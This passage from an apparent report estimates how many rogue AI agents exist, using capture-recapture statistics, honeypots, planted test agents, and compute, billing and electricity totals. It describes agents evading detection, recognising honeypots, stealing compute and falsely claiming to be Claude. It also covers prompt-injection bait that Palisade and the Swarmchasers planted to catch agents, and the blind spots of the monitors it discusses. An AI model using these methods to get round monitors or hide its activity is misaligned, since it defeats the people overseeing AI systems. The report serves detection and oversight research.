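unseen = (A only × B only × C only × all three) / (A and B only × A and C only × B and C only)

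In the two-type example, adding a third channel with the same blind spot improves the estimate slightly at first, then makes it worse. In month 7 the formula gives a population of 53, which is better than 39 but still far below the true population of 182. In month 12 it gives about 1,010 when the true number is 230. These figures use expected group sizes, so the error isn't due to chance. Binette and Steorts prove that, in general, if agents differ only in a single overall detectability, a two-list estimate is too low, but an estimate from three or more lists that leaves out the highest-order interaction term can be wrong in either direction.

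Adding lists beyond the third may not help much. In one calculation, Binette and Steorts assume that detectability varies moderately and that about three-quarters of the population is on no list. The resulting estimates are about half the true size. Going from two lists to three reduces the error considerably, but going from three to six makes almost no difference.

Binette and Steorts also studied how such models perform on lists of potential victims of modern slavery. In 2013, British organisations including the police, local authorities and charities had identified 2,744 people, of whom only 221 were on more than one of five combined lists. The Home Office estimated the total at 10,000 to 13,000. Binette and Steorts found that this kind of estimate can depend on a minor software setting, the threshold for deciding which pairs of lists to treat as dependent. One published threshold gave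 a 95% interval of about 10,000 to 15,000, and a very slightly lower one gave 10,000 to 30,000.

Nobody knows the true number of victims, so Binette and Steorts tested the models on smaller populations of known size. For example, they treated the 94 people on the local authorities' list as the whole population and estimated its size from how the other lists overlapped among the 40 who were also on those lists. They ran 11 such tests on British, Dutch and Australian data. The median estimate was 14% to 39% too low, depending on the model, and intervals that should have contained the true size 95% of the time did so in 60% to 90% of tests. The simplest model, which treats all lists as independent, did no worse than the others.

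Binette and Steorts call these results highly encouraging, but note that everyone in the tests was on at least one list, so the tests leave out people whom no organisation notices. The validation therefore has survivorship bias. An agency would make the same mistake if it tested its method only on rogue AI agents it had already caught.

Sparse data also make it hard to estimate how lists depend on each other. *Model fitting in Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019) notes this problem in the slavery data, where some combinations of lists never occur. An agency that finds five agents a month in each channel would have far less data.

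### Different populations behind the same data

Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that reasonable models of how detectability varies can predict essentially identical observations from populations of very different sizes. Even a huge sample may therefore not show which model is right.

Suppose four channels with equal detection rates find 650 agents between them. Of these, 280 appear in one channel, 180 in two, 120 in three and 70 in all four. At least two explanations predict exactly these proportions. In one, three-quarters of agents have a 25% chance of appearing in each channel and the rest have a 75% chance, which means that 853 agents exist and the channels missed 203. In the other, detectability follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities, and is close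 to zero for many agents. In that case 1,280 agents exist and the channels missed 630. Chao's lower bound of 813 is correct in both cases, so it can't help choose between them.

Link gave this pair of distributions in a reply to *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* (Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini, 2006). Holzmann and colleagues had proved that the data determine the population size if the analyst knows which family of distributions is correct. For example, four channels are enough if there are at most two types of agent, and six if there are at most three. Link agreed with the mathematics but found it "not very reassuring", because analysts usually choose a family for convenience. An agency could solve the two-type example with four channels if it knew that the agents came in exactly two types, but it is hard to see how it would know that.

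The problem also arises when every agent has some chance of being found. In *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, Link (2004) constructed two populations in which every animal had at least a 5% chance of being caught at least once in six attempts. The two populations produced identical data, but one had about 15 uncaught animals for every 100 caught and the other had about 22. In another example, two common distributions of capture probability gave almost the same data over five attempts, but one implied 83 uncaught animals per 100 caught and the other implied 156.

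### Stating the assumption

*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) says that every estimate needs an assumption linking observed to unobserved individuals, and that the data cannot test it. According to the paper, analysts often leave this assumption implicit. They may compare several models by how well each fits the lists, without noticing that the models make different assumptions about who is missing. The paper recommends that researchers state the assumption, defend it from knowledge of how the lists were made, and publish no estimate if they can't defend any such assumption.

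Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues use the example of civilians killed in the Kosovo war between March and June 1999. Four lists together named 4,400 victims. Three came from separate interviews with refugees by the American Bar Association, Human Rights Watch and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), and the fourth came from exhumations. The researchers considered it plausible that the bar association and Human Rights Watch lists were independent, because the interviewers had covered similar areas and made no overt effort to include or avoid each other's witnesses. The bar association's list had 1,528 victims, Human Rights Watch's had 685, and 108 were on both. From these figures, the Lincoln-Petersen formula estimates 9,691 deaths.

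An earlier analysis instead assumed that the four lists had no four-way interaction, which gives 16,941 deaths from the same data, with a 95% interval of 5,304 to 28,579. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer to assume that two lists are independent, partly because people can judge whether that is plausible, whereas hardly anyone has an intuition about four-way interactions. The estimate still depends on which two lists are chosen. If the bar association and OSCE lists were assumed independent, the same formula would give about 5,970 deaths.

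They then tested how much the estimate depends on the two lists being independent. Human Rights Watch had chosen some areas because of reports of abuses there, so the victims it listed might have been more likely to appear on the bar association's list. If being on the Human Rights Watch list raised the odds of being on the bar association's list by a factor of about 1.4, the estimate would rise from 9,691 to 12,942. A reader who knows how the interviews worked can judge whether that factor is realistic.

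An agency could publish the same kind of range for rogue agents, but it could not assume that the factor stays constant. In the two-type example, the factor that would correct the two-channel estimate is about 1.4 in month 1, 11 in month 7 and 3.9 in month 12. It changes because removal changes the mix of agents, even though neither channel has changed. If an agency measured the right factor in month 1 and applied it in month 7, it would estimate 44 agents. The uncorrected estimate is 39, and the true number is 182.

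## Honeypots and planted test agents

The agency can measure detectability directly, so that it relies less on assumptions about the agents that no channel found. For instance, it can set out a decoy and calculate how likely an agent is to run into it, or release a known number of harmless agents and count how many its staff find.

The network telescopes and honeypots that record DDoS attacks could also record rogue agents. A telescope monitors unused addresses that nobody has a good reason to contact, so much of its traffic comes from software that tries one address after another in search of targets. It only records incoming traffic, whereas a honeypot imitates something useful to an intruder, such as a server or a password. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), who studied ways of detecting AI attackers, point out that a honeypot has no legitimate users, so any contact with it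 is suspicious and false alarms are rare. But to interpret a decline in contacts, the agency needs to know how many agents never encountered the honeypot.

### Agents that probe less

Suppose an agent looks for machines by trying random addresses, and a telescope covers a share f of all addresses. Each probe misses the telescope with probability 1 − f, so n probes all miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance that the telescope records the agent at least once is therefore

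1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A network telescope that monitors 1/256 of the 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, or about 17 million, records 98% of agents that send 1,000 probes a month but only 32% of those that send 100. If every agent cut its probes from 1,000 a month to 100, the number recorded would fall by two-thirds even though no agent had been removed. Agents might do this because they have found enough machines, without trying to hide.

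The telescope's records can help to tell this apart from a real decline, because they also show how often each agent turned up:

| Population | Agents recorded | Probes recorded | Probes per recorded agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 agents sending 1,000 probes each | 98 | 391 | 4.0 |
| 33 agents sending 1,000 probes each | 32 | 129 | 4.0 |
| 100 agents sending 100 probes each | 32 | 39 | 1.2 |

This check fails if some agents probe much more than others. If 30 of the 100 agents keep sending 1,000 probes and the other 70 almost stop, the records look nearly the same as they would if only 30 agents were left.

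An agent that chooses its targets from a list or a search engine may never contact an unused address, however many machines it attacks. The OpenAI agents that wrote on the German wiki, for example, were looking for working websites. Monitoring unused addresses may work better inside an organisation, where an intruder without a map of the network has to explore. IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* gives the example of an IT team that routes unused internal addresses to one monitored place, where any scan would probably deserve investigation.

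### What Palisade's honeypot caught

Simple scripts carry out most attacks on exposed servers, so a honeypot for AI agents needs a way to tell agents from scripts. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, describe one they ran at Palisade Research. It imitated a vulnerable server that accepts remote logins. They spread it over ten internet addresses in various countries, gave it domain names that looked sensitive and had it indexed by search engines that hackers use.

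Reworr and Volkov then placed instructions to language models in text that the server displays, such as its welcome message and the output of common commands. A script can't understand these instructions and carries on as before. An AI agent may take them for part of its task and run the unusual command they ask for. A curious human might too, so the researchers also timed the replies. Their own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while human testers needed several seconds to read and type. Scripts are about as fast as AI agents, so speed alone doesn't identify an agent. Palisade classifies a visitor that follows the instructions as a potential agent, and one that also replies quickly as a confirmed agent.

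Palisade Research's honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents in about three months. By December 2025, its dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, listed 16.6 million attempts, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. Mittelsteadt and colleagues give the latest figures, for early 2026, as over 21 million attempts and the same agent counts.

More than four million further attempts included no new potential agent. How strongly this suggests that AI attackers had become rarer depends on how agents are counted, because the 14 potential agents on the dashboard are 14 attempts from just seven addresses. If each attempt was a separate agent, there should have been between three and four more at the earlier rate, and chance alone would produce none only about 3% of the time. If each address was one agent, the earlier rate was half as high, and chance would produce none about 16%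 of the time.

Other evidence makes a real decline hard to believe. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a September 2025 campaign in which AI agents did most of the work of attacking about thirty organisations. In February 2026, researchers discovered another AI-assisted attack, on Mexican government systems and water utilities.

The honeypot may instead have become less sensitive. Its count depends on two probabilities:

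detectability = chance of contact × chance of recognition after contact

Reworr and Volkov set their time limit using agents built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Developers have since worked to make models ignore instructions planted in the text they read, and some newer models reason at length before they reply. An attacker who switched to a newer model could therefore go uncounted without trying to hide.

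The chance of contact is probably low for many attackers, too. Reworr and Volkov warn that their honeypot received only a limited part of the world's attack traffic, and that attackers who target better-protected systems may behave differently.

Even a honeypot visitor confirmed to be an AI agent may not be rogue. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, nobody has solved the problem of distinguishing highly autonomous agents under human control from those outside it. They suggest placing honeypots around resources that a self-sustaining agent would need, such as GPU clusters, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. This should make a rogue agent more likely to encounter a honeypot, but criminals want the same resources, so agents under their control could trigger it too.

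### One captured agent and 127,000 requests

The security company Symantec ran a honeypot that looked like an unprotected AI service. The honeypot received over 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses before Symantec published its findings on 21 October (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Most of the requests were searches for reachable AI models, attempts to use stolen access keys and probes for exposed configuration files, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026).

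In the summer, someone sent the honeypot the full instructions for an AI agent, expecting a real model to carry them out at its owner's expense. The instructions were to find new targets, break in, steal credentials and install cryptocurrency-mining software, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The honeypot recorded the instructions but did not carry them out. People had built this agent and were trying to run it, so it was a criminal tool rather than a rogue agent. It could become rogue if its operators lost control of it.

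The number of operators behind the 127,000 requests is unknown, and it can't be determined by counting addresses because one operator can use many. For example, a day after the agent's instructions arrived, a request to decode a script that installs mining software came from a different address. Symantec's researchers describe that address as "rotated", which suggests that the sender was switching between several.

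Large totals can also come from very few sources. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores* (2026) reports that another company, GreyNoise, recorded 91,403 attack sessions against exposed AI systems between October 2025 and January 2026, all from two campaigns. If one campaign had ended, tens of thousands of sessions might have disappeared because a single group had stopped. The article also reports that Zenity Labs identified three operators who took over exposed AI servers between March and May. One sent a 140,000-character message to load an attack framework, while another loaded a different set of 150 hacking tools. Details like these are a better basis than addresses for counting operators.

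The telescope formula also shows roughly how many decoys a defender would need. Researchers found 175,000 publicly accessible servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting AI models. With one decoy among them, an agent that chose 1,000 servers at random would have about a 0.6% chance of hitting it. With 100 decoys, the chance of hitting at least one would be about 44%. An agent that tried every server would hit all the decoys, so the same decoys can detect thorough agents far more often than selective ones.

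*Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that attackers can also recognise honeypots and avoid them. If more of them learn to do so, detections will fall even if the number of attacks doesn't.

### The agents that answered

In October 2026, the Swarmchasers, a group of independent researchers, used bait to contact AI agents that were still running. The agents had been trying to get data from Amap, a Chinese navigation service owned by Alibaba. They often worked through urlquery, where Cable and colleagues had earlier found traces of OpenAI's agents. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* reports that in each run, the agents tried to find out what share of Amap users arrived at each entrance to a single place, such as a zoo. The researchers traced the activity to Tencent's cloud and recorded more than 2,600 attempts between 28 September and 8 October.

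The Swarmchasers published a preliminary report on 4 October. The next day, the agents went quiet for about eight hours and then resumed, sending their results to the same online inbox as before. Anyone who checked only during those hours might have concluded that publicity had ended the activity.

The agents also appear to have read the report. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't*, one of them used the word "fleet", the researchers' own term for the group. A single common word is weak evidence, but the researchers then ran a better test by adding text to the report, invisible to human readers, that invited agents to send questions to a new inbox. Infobae's *Agentes de IA chinos se unieron al grupo de agentes de IA* (2026) reports that about ten messages had arrived by the following day. Some of the agents had almost certainly read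 the report, since the invitation was in its hidden text.

TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’* (2026) reports that the agents' last recorded activity was on 8 October and that they had not returned by 14 October. Tencent then said that it had been using the agents to evaluate other companies' models. In a statement included in TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* (2026), Tencent acknowledged unintended browsing but said a review had found "no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination". It added that it was tightening network access controls and agent monitoring.

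On this account the agents had an operator, so they weren't rogue in the strict sense. According to The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*, the Swarmchasers use "rogue" more loosely, for agents that act outside their intended scope or complete a task in unintended ways.

The agents may have gone silent because the evaluation finished on 8 October or because Tencent cut off their internet access. But the researchers could follow the agents only through public scans and inboxes, so they would also have lost sight of agents that switched to other tools. Publishing the report made such a switch more likely, because the agents could read how the researchers had found them. Someone had also left a note in the agents' original inbox, citing the report and telling the operator to change its infrastructure. An agency that publishes its detection methods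 should therefore be careful about comparing counts from before and after publication.

The researchers could tell little from the replies to the bait about how many agents there were. They counted 1,810 scans on 4 October alone, but usually only four to eight runs were active at once, and the researchers could not rule out that a handful of fast agents had produced all the scans. The agents' descriptions of themselves were also unreliable. Several said they were Anthropic's Claude, but after analysing their writing, the researchers thought this unlikely. They found it more plausible that Tencent had instructed the agents to call themselves Claude Code.

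The researchers could test whether their bait still works by asking their own agent a question about a Chinese zoo and seeing whether it finds the hidden text and writes to the inbox. If it does, the lack of messages since 8 October becomes better evidence that the original agents have stopped or lost their internet access. If it doesn't, similar agents could still be running without finding the inbox.

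### Releasing agents to be found

An agent that defenders release for this purpose is a planted test agent. It is harmless and authorised, and it shows how often their detectors find an agent of its kind. If the agency plants T test agents and its search finds t of them along with n real ones, then

N ≈ n × T / t

This is the Lincoln-Petersen formula, with the planted agents as the marked group. The agency knows T exactly, just as Wald knew how many planes had taken off.

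Software engineers have used a similar method, called error seeding, since Harlan Mills of IBM proposed it in the early 1970s. Someone inserts known bugs into a program, and testers look for bugs without knowing which ones were inserted. If they find 40% of the inserted bugs, they have probably found about 40% of the real ones, provided that both kinds are equally hard to find.

Airports use threat image projection to test the staff who screen luggage. Software inserts images of weapons or explosives into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reports them. The tests take place during ordinary shifts, so they measure how well screeners do when they are tired or the queue is long. The agency should likewise plant its test agents without telling the analysts who search for them. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so analysts may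 get worse at finding rogue agents as the campaign succeeds. Regular tests would reveal that decline.

Suppose the agency runs 50 test agents each month. In the first month, it finds 20 of them and 120 real agents. Some months later, it finds only 24 real agents. The table shows two possible test results for the later month, with ranges that account only for chance in the test results.

| | First month | Later month, 4 test agents found | Later month, 20 test agents found |
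|---|---|---|---|
| Real agents found | 120 | 24 | 24 |
| Estimated detectability | 40% | 8% | 40% |
| Estimated population | 300 | 300 | 60 |
| 95% range | 220–450 | 125–1,080 | 44–91 |

The count falls by 80% in both cases. If the search finds only four test agents in the later month, the best estimate is that the population hasn't changed and the search has become much worse. If it finds 20 again, the estimate falls to 60. Fifty test agents are enough to distinguish these two cases, but the population estimate is imprecise when the search finds few of them. With 400 test agents and 32 found, the estimate would still be 300, but the range would narrow to roughly 220–430.

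A drop in the number of test agents found is strong evidence of a problem with the search, but a steady number is less informative because test agents don't change unless their designers change them. If the real agents have learned to hide or moved elsewhere, the agency can still find 20 of its 50 test agents while missing nearly all the real ones, which makes the estimate of 60 far too low.

AI companies have accidentally released agents that could serve a similar purpose to planted test agents. The Amap agents ran for nearly a week before outside researchers noticed them. If Tencent published how many runs it had started and when, the Swarmchasers could calculate what share they had detected. Tencent would have to include the runs that nobody noticed, or the calculation would suffer from survivorship bias.

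### Test agents modelled on captured ones

The agency's obvious source for designing a realistic test agent is the behavior of the rogue agents it has captured. These tend to be more conspicuous than the agents still at large, so test agents based on them will be too easy to find.

In the two-type example, the agency finds 50% of conspicuous agents and 2% of inconspicuous ones each month. By month 7, conspicuous agents are only 14% of the population but 80% of the month's captures. Suppose the agency matches its test agents to those captures, planting 40 conspicuous ones and ten inconspicuous ones. It should find about 20 of the 50, or 40%, but the average detection rate for the real population is 8.6%. Dividing the month's 15.6 expected captures by 40% gives an estimated population of 39, when the true number is 182.

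Two channels that miss the same kinds of agents also gave an estimate of 39 for month 7. In both methods, the agency measures detectability on agents it found because they were easy to find. If it kept using test agents modelled on its month 1 captures, nearly all of which were conspicuous, its estimate would be slightly worse, at 31.

The agency can avoid this error if it can tell how well hidden each captured agent was. It can then plant test agents of each type and estimate each type's population separately. In month 7 it expects to catch about 12.5 conspicuous agents, which implies a population of 25, and 3.1 inconspicuous ones, which implies 157. These estimates add up to the true total of 182.

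The estimate would be uncertain because each inconspicuous capture stands for 50 agents. Catching one inconspicuous agent instead of three would give an estimate of about 75, and catching five would give about 275. The 2% detection rate is also hard to measure. With 50 inconspicuous test agents, the agency would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding none, and it would have to plant about 1,000 to find 20.

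This method still assigns no test agents to types that the agency has never caught. The agency could ask people who haven't seen its files to design some of the test agents, or use agents that others built for different purposes. *Honeyval* (2026) describes a laboratory version of this approach, in which researchers tested honeypots with a simple agent of their own and two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. Unless the researchers told them otherwise, the agents could report that they had detected a honeypot and leave. Such experiments can estimate how a honeypot performs once an agent reaches it, but not how often agents outside the laboratory would reach it.

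Outside the laboratory, the agency needs permission to run test agents on other people's machines. The owners who agree may be the ones who monitor their machines most carefully, which would make detectability look too high. But a harmless test agent can't steal credentials or attack its neighbours, so it may set off fewer alarms than a real one, which would make detectability look too low.

The agency should publish separate results for each kind of test agent. Suppose that in month 7 it finds 40% of the test agents modelled on captured agents and 2% of those that outsiders designed to be quiet. The same 15.6 expected detections would imply a population of 39 if all real agents resembled the first group and 780 if all resembled the second. The true figure of 182 lies between these estimates, but if real agents were harder to find than any test agent, even 780 might be too low.

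## Compute use and money flows

Planted test agents measure how often a search finds agents like them, but the agents still at large may be quite different. The agency can avoid part of this problem by measuring something that agents use up. A running agent needs computation, and someone has to pay for it, whether that is the agent itself or the owner of a machine it has broken into. If the average agent uses an amount r of some resource each month, then

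total use by rogue agents = N × r

This equation has no term for detectability, because a power meter or billing system records what agents consume even if no analyst has identified any of them. A water company estimates its leaks in a similar way, by subtracting the water it billed for from the water it pumped.

In the two-type example, the agency's count falls by two-thirds between months 7 and 12, while the population grows from 182 to 230. If every agent costs the same to run, total spending on them rises by 26%. An agency that could see this increase would know its count was misleading.

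A total can also give an upper limit on the population, which the overlap between detectors can't do without further assumptions. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs, and its records explain 99.8% of the hours they worked. The remainder is equivalent to 20 GPUs running full-time. If a rogue model needs at least one GPU, no more than 20 such models can be running in that remainder. In general,

N ≤ unexplained use / the least an agent can run on

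The limit holds only if the explanations are right. A job that an agent runs under a customer's stolen password looks like the customer's own work, so the data centre would count it as explained. The 20 models could also serve a larger number of agents, as the captured GPUs did in Guan and colleagues' worm experiment.

### What an agent costs to run

In a study of outside detection from the research group Arcadia Impact, Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent could write 5 million tokens (word fragments) a day. At June 2026 prices, that cost about $75. The 230 agents of month 12 would therefore cost $6.3 million a year, and 100,000 agents $2.7 billion.

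This figure could be too low, because it covers only the text that the model writes, and providers also charge for the text it reads. It could also be too high, because agents can cut their costs. Bollinger and colleagues describe a test in which researchers asked an agent to build a phone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Partway through, the agent reorganised its work unprompted and cut its running costs by a factor of ten. If 230 rogue agents did the same, an analyst who still assumed $75 a day would conclude that only 23 were left.

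So r can drift, just as detectability can, and removal can be the cause. Heavy users of computing power are probably easier to find, so the agents that survive a campaign may be those that use less. Suppose conspicuous agents in the two-type example cost $75 a day to run and inconspicuous ones $7.50. Between months 7 and 12, total spending then falls by 41%, from about $3,000 a day to $1,800, even though the population grows by a quarter. Spending starts to rise only one month before the count does. Measuring r on captured agents wouldn't help much, because most of those were conspicuous.

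There is a limit to how far r can fall. An agent can keep working while almost undetectable, but it can't do much work with almost no computation. Low total compute use is therefore some reassurance that rogue agents are doing little, even if many of them are idle.

### Who can see the computing

Bollinger and colleagues divide agents into four types by where they run, and ask what an outsider with no special access could observe about each type.

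| Type of agent | Where it runs | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-hosted | In an organisation's own cloud environment, using a model provider's service | Only accidents, such as a badly configured dashboard or an exposed log file |
| Embedded in a vendor's product | In software that one vendor supplies to many clients | The vendor's general security standards and any published list of its software components |
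| Hybrid | On a local machine, which sends each step of reasoning to a model provider | Connections to the provider's known addresses |
| Fully local | Entirely on hardware that its operator controls, using a model anyone can download | Almost nothing, apart from occasional leaks or flaws in public code |

Companies can see much more than outsiders can. For the first three types, a model provider or vendor runs the model or buys access to it, so some company has a record of how much the agent computes. Bollinger and colleagues note that some providers let business customers turn off logging of what they send and receive. But a provider that charges by the token still has to count tokens, so it should have a record of the total even without the content.

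An agent that runs entirely on local hardware has no provider and no bill, and only the machine's owner can measure its compute use. Some experts interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues doubted that this blind spot matters much yet. One software engineer said that models on consumer hardware costing under $5,000 are "really not that smart". That is a fair point about consumer hardware, but rogue agents might not be limited to it. In experiments by Palisade and by Guan and colleagues, agents ran models on GPU machines that they had broken into, although the researchers had set those machines up as targets.

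A removal campaign could also leave only the agents that spending data misses. Suppose 900 of 1,000 rogue agents pay a provider for model access and 100 run models locally. The provider closes all 900 agents' accounts. Rogue agents' spending on its service falls from about $2 million a month to zero, while the 100 local agents keep operating. An agency tracking this spending would be right that 90% of the agents had gone, but it could no longer use the data to learn anything about the rest.

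### Traffic to model providers

A frontier model needs at least eight to 16 GPUs, and some designs need 72 or more, according to a cybersecurity director whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed. Few companies operate such machines at scale. An agent that depends on a frontier model must send its reasoning to one of these companies, and the director called monitoring traffic to their addresses "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

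But lawful software sends the same traffic. Another interviewee, a software engineer, thought it "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and people, because agents increasingly use the same devices and connections. The two experts may have been thinking of different situations. A connection to a model provider deserves investigation if it comes from a machine that has no reason to use AI, such as a hospital's heating controller, but means very little if it comes from a software company's office.

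A provider's total sales don't show whether a rogue AI population has been suppressed, because ordinary growth can hide the agents' spending. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that major model providers' revenue had grown fivefold in a year. At that rate, a provider with sales of $10 billion a year would add as much to its daily sales every three and a half hours as 230 agents would spend in a day.

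Traffic between rogue agents and AI providers can be hard to recognise. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) studies agents that employees run at work without approval. These agents have users, so they aren't rogue, but they leave similar traces. Their traffic is encrypted and often passes through a content-delivery network, whose shared servers carry many unrelated services from the same addresses. An agent can also buy access through a reseller, or through a relay whose name has no obvious connection with AI. Many programs can switch between these routes with a change to a single setting. If rogue agents moved from direct connections to relays, a monitor that recognised only the providers' own addresses would record a decline in traffic even if the agents were just as active.

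Canale and Soulis therefore looked for agents on the computer itself. Their program, Agent Detector, checks which service a process contacts and combines this with other evidence, such as configuration files and installed software. They tested it five times on one Windows workstation, with 12 artificial agents and nine harmless workloads. Some of the harmless workloads were "behavioural twins", which acted exactly like an agent but contacted a service unrelated to AI. Two simple rules based on behaviour alone flagged every twin, while Agent Detector flagged none and found each agent in most runs.

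The program's main weakness was timing. When a provider used a shared network, the program could identify the connection only while Windows had the looked-up name cached, which was between one and five minutes. Each scan had only about a one in three chance of catching an agent that worked intermittently. If scans are independent, 24 hourly scans would catch such an agent at least once with a probability of 99.99%. But scans that ran on the hour could all miss an agent that always worked between 10 and 20 minutes past. An agency that extended this method to many computers would need to scan at random times, or a change in the agents' schedule could look like a fall in their number.

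### Bills on stolen accounts

When an agent steals its computing power, the cost moves to someone else's bill, so it may still be possible to follow the money even though the agent pays nothing. For instance, the operators of the agent that Symantec's honeypot captured expected the owner of an exposed AI service to pay for the agent's reasoning.

Whether an owner notices the extra cost depends on the account. At $75 a day, one agent adds about $2,300 to a monthly bill, which would be hard to miss in an account that normally costs $1,000. In an account that costs $1 million a month and normally varies by 5%, the cost of about 22 agents could fall within the usual variation. An agent could also spread its use over 100 small accounts, adding about $23 a month to each. Few owners would question that, although the provider might notice 100 accounts receiving the same instructions.

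Software could look for unusual bills or server activity automatically, but a security engineer with years of experience in detection told Bollinger and colleagues that "we never really succeeded at that". Hand-written signatures for known threats worked better in practice, but they find only attackers who resemble earlier ones, as do the volunteers' searches for known names and phrases.

Cryptocurrency miners, such as those who used Coinhive's code, also steal computing power, so a fall in the price of a cryptocurrency could reduce the total amount stolen without removing any rogue agents.

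### What the FBI learned inside Hive

Defenders who rely on account owners to report theft need to know what share of owners do so. Normally nobody can measure this, because victims who don't report the theft don't appear in any record. The FBI got an unusual chance to measure it for ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key.

The ransomware group Hive attacked more than 1,500 victims in over 80 countries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2023). In July 2022, FBI agents secretly gained access to the control panel Hive used to run its attacks. They watched for seven months and offered decryption keys to over 1,300 victims before they and their European partners seized the group's servers. Speaking about those months, FBI director Christopher Wray said that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported a problem to law enforcement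 (Rev, *Attorney General Merrick Garland Makes Ransomware Announcement Transcript*, 2023).

The FBI could calculate this percentage because it had the attackers' own list of victims, which did not depend on who came forward. Similarly, if rogue agents shared a message board or a task list, a defender with secret access to it could check how many of its users the ordinary search had found. This check would still miss agents that never used the shared board or list.

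A low reporting rate, like low detectability, distorts a trend only if the rate changes. A few months after the Hive operation, officials believed that ransomware attacks had declined since 2021, but low reporting left this uncertain (Friedman, 2023, *Stakeholders highlight ransomware trends under limited visibility*).

Reporting rates may change over time. ITPro's *Ransomware attacks are rising* points out that companies may pay quietly to avoid bad publicity, and they may do so more often when the news is full of attacks. Wray's single figure covers one group over seven months, so it can't show whether the reporting rate was changing.

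It is also unclear whether owners of hijacked cloud accounts would report the theft more or less often than Hive's victims reported attacks. Owners may never notice the theft, whereas a ransomware victim can hardly miss an attack. But owners who do notice have good reason to contact the cloud provider, which might cancel the charge. The agency would do better to ask providers how many refunds they gave than to wait for owners to call the police.

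### Electricity

An agent can steal an account or disguise its traffic, but the processors it runs on still draw power. A server with eight high-end GPUs, the smallest machine that the cybersecurity director thought adequate for a frontier model, draws roughly 10 kilowatts. If each of 230 rogue agents kept one such server busy, together they would draw about 2.3 megawatts.

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA, or about 55,000 MW on average. The 230 agents would account for 0.004% of that. Data-centre consumption grew by 17% in 2025, or about 22 MW a day, so the agents would add about as much load as the industry normally adds in two and a half hours. Even 100,000 agents, drawing 1,000 MW, would add 1.8%, and an analyst who saw that increase might conclude that the industry was growing about six weeks ahead of the forecast.

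These calculations probably exaggerate the signal, because one such server can run many agents at once. Writing 5 million tokens a day averages only 58 tokens a second, far fewer than the server can produce when it handles many requests together.

The IEA estimates that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If that continued and agents did the same work, a rogue population could grow tenfold in a year without using more electricity. But the IEA also finds that agentic tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query, so a population that took on harder work could use more electricity without growing. Investigators would therefore have to measure r again each time they estimated a change in N from a change in electricity use.

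An extra server is easier to detect from electricity use at a small site than at a large one. A 10 kW server running continuously uses about 7,300 kilowatt-hours a month, several times as much as an ordinary home. If an accountant's office had a server that normally sat idle, the extra use could easily show up on its bill. In an AI data centre, the load can swing by more than half of the rated capacity within a second, so an extra server would not be noticeable in a momentary reading. Monthly totals average out these swings, but someone would have to compare them with the jobs customers had ordered. Outsiders seldom have even the totals, because open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption, according to the IEA.

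### How many agents each total could reveal

Whether a total can reveal a rogue population depends on how much of the total already varies for unknown reasons. The table shows how many agents, at $75 a day or 10 kW each, would account for the unexplained part of several totals. The unexplained shares are assumptions, and the one for the worldwide total is generous.

| Total | Size | Unexplained part | Agents that would fill it |
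|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by all data centres | 55,000 MW | 1% | About 55,000 |
| Sales of a large model provider | $10 billion a year | 1% | About 3,700 |
| Electricity used by one large data centre | 100 MW | 1% | 100 |
| A large company's cloud account | $1 million a month | 5% | 22 |
| A small company's cloud account | $1,000 a month | 20% | Fewer than one |

A population of 230 agents would be too small to notice in the first two totals. It could show up in the third if all the agents were in one data centre, and in the last if each had its own small account. Rogue agents would begin to show up in world statistics only when there were tens of thousands of them, and other evidence would presumably have appeared by then. If each agent could run a small model on a single GPU, using 0.5 kW, over a million could run on 1% of the world's data-centre load.

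The agency should therefore ask many companies to check their own totals. Agents could still move to companies that don't, but each check would put an upper limit on the number of agents in the accounts it covered. Unlike anything honeypots and test agents can provide, that limit would include agents of a kind nobody had seen before.

### Following cryptocurrency

Some agents might earn money and pay for their own servers. An agent has no passport to open a bank account with, so it might well use cryptocurrency.

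Most cryptocurrencies record every payment on a blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read. It shows the amount of each payment and the addresses that sent and received it, but not who controls them. An investigator starts with an address that other evidence has tied to a crime, such as the one in a ransom demand. The investigator then works out which other addresses the same party probably controls, for example because they are repeatedly used together to fund payments, and follows the money until it reaches a business that knows who its customers are. This is often an exchange where people turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money and may have to prove their identity.

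Tracing payments can uncover cases that nobody reported. Burns Koven (2026), testifying to the US Senate for the blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis, said that tracing can identify additional victims of a known criminal. Similarly, if a rogue agent's wallet had paid a hosting company, the company's other customers would be worth checking for more rogue agents.

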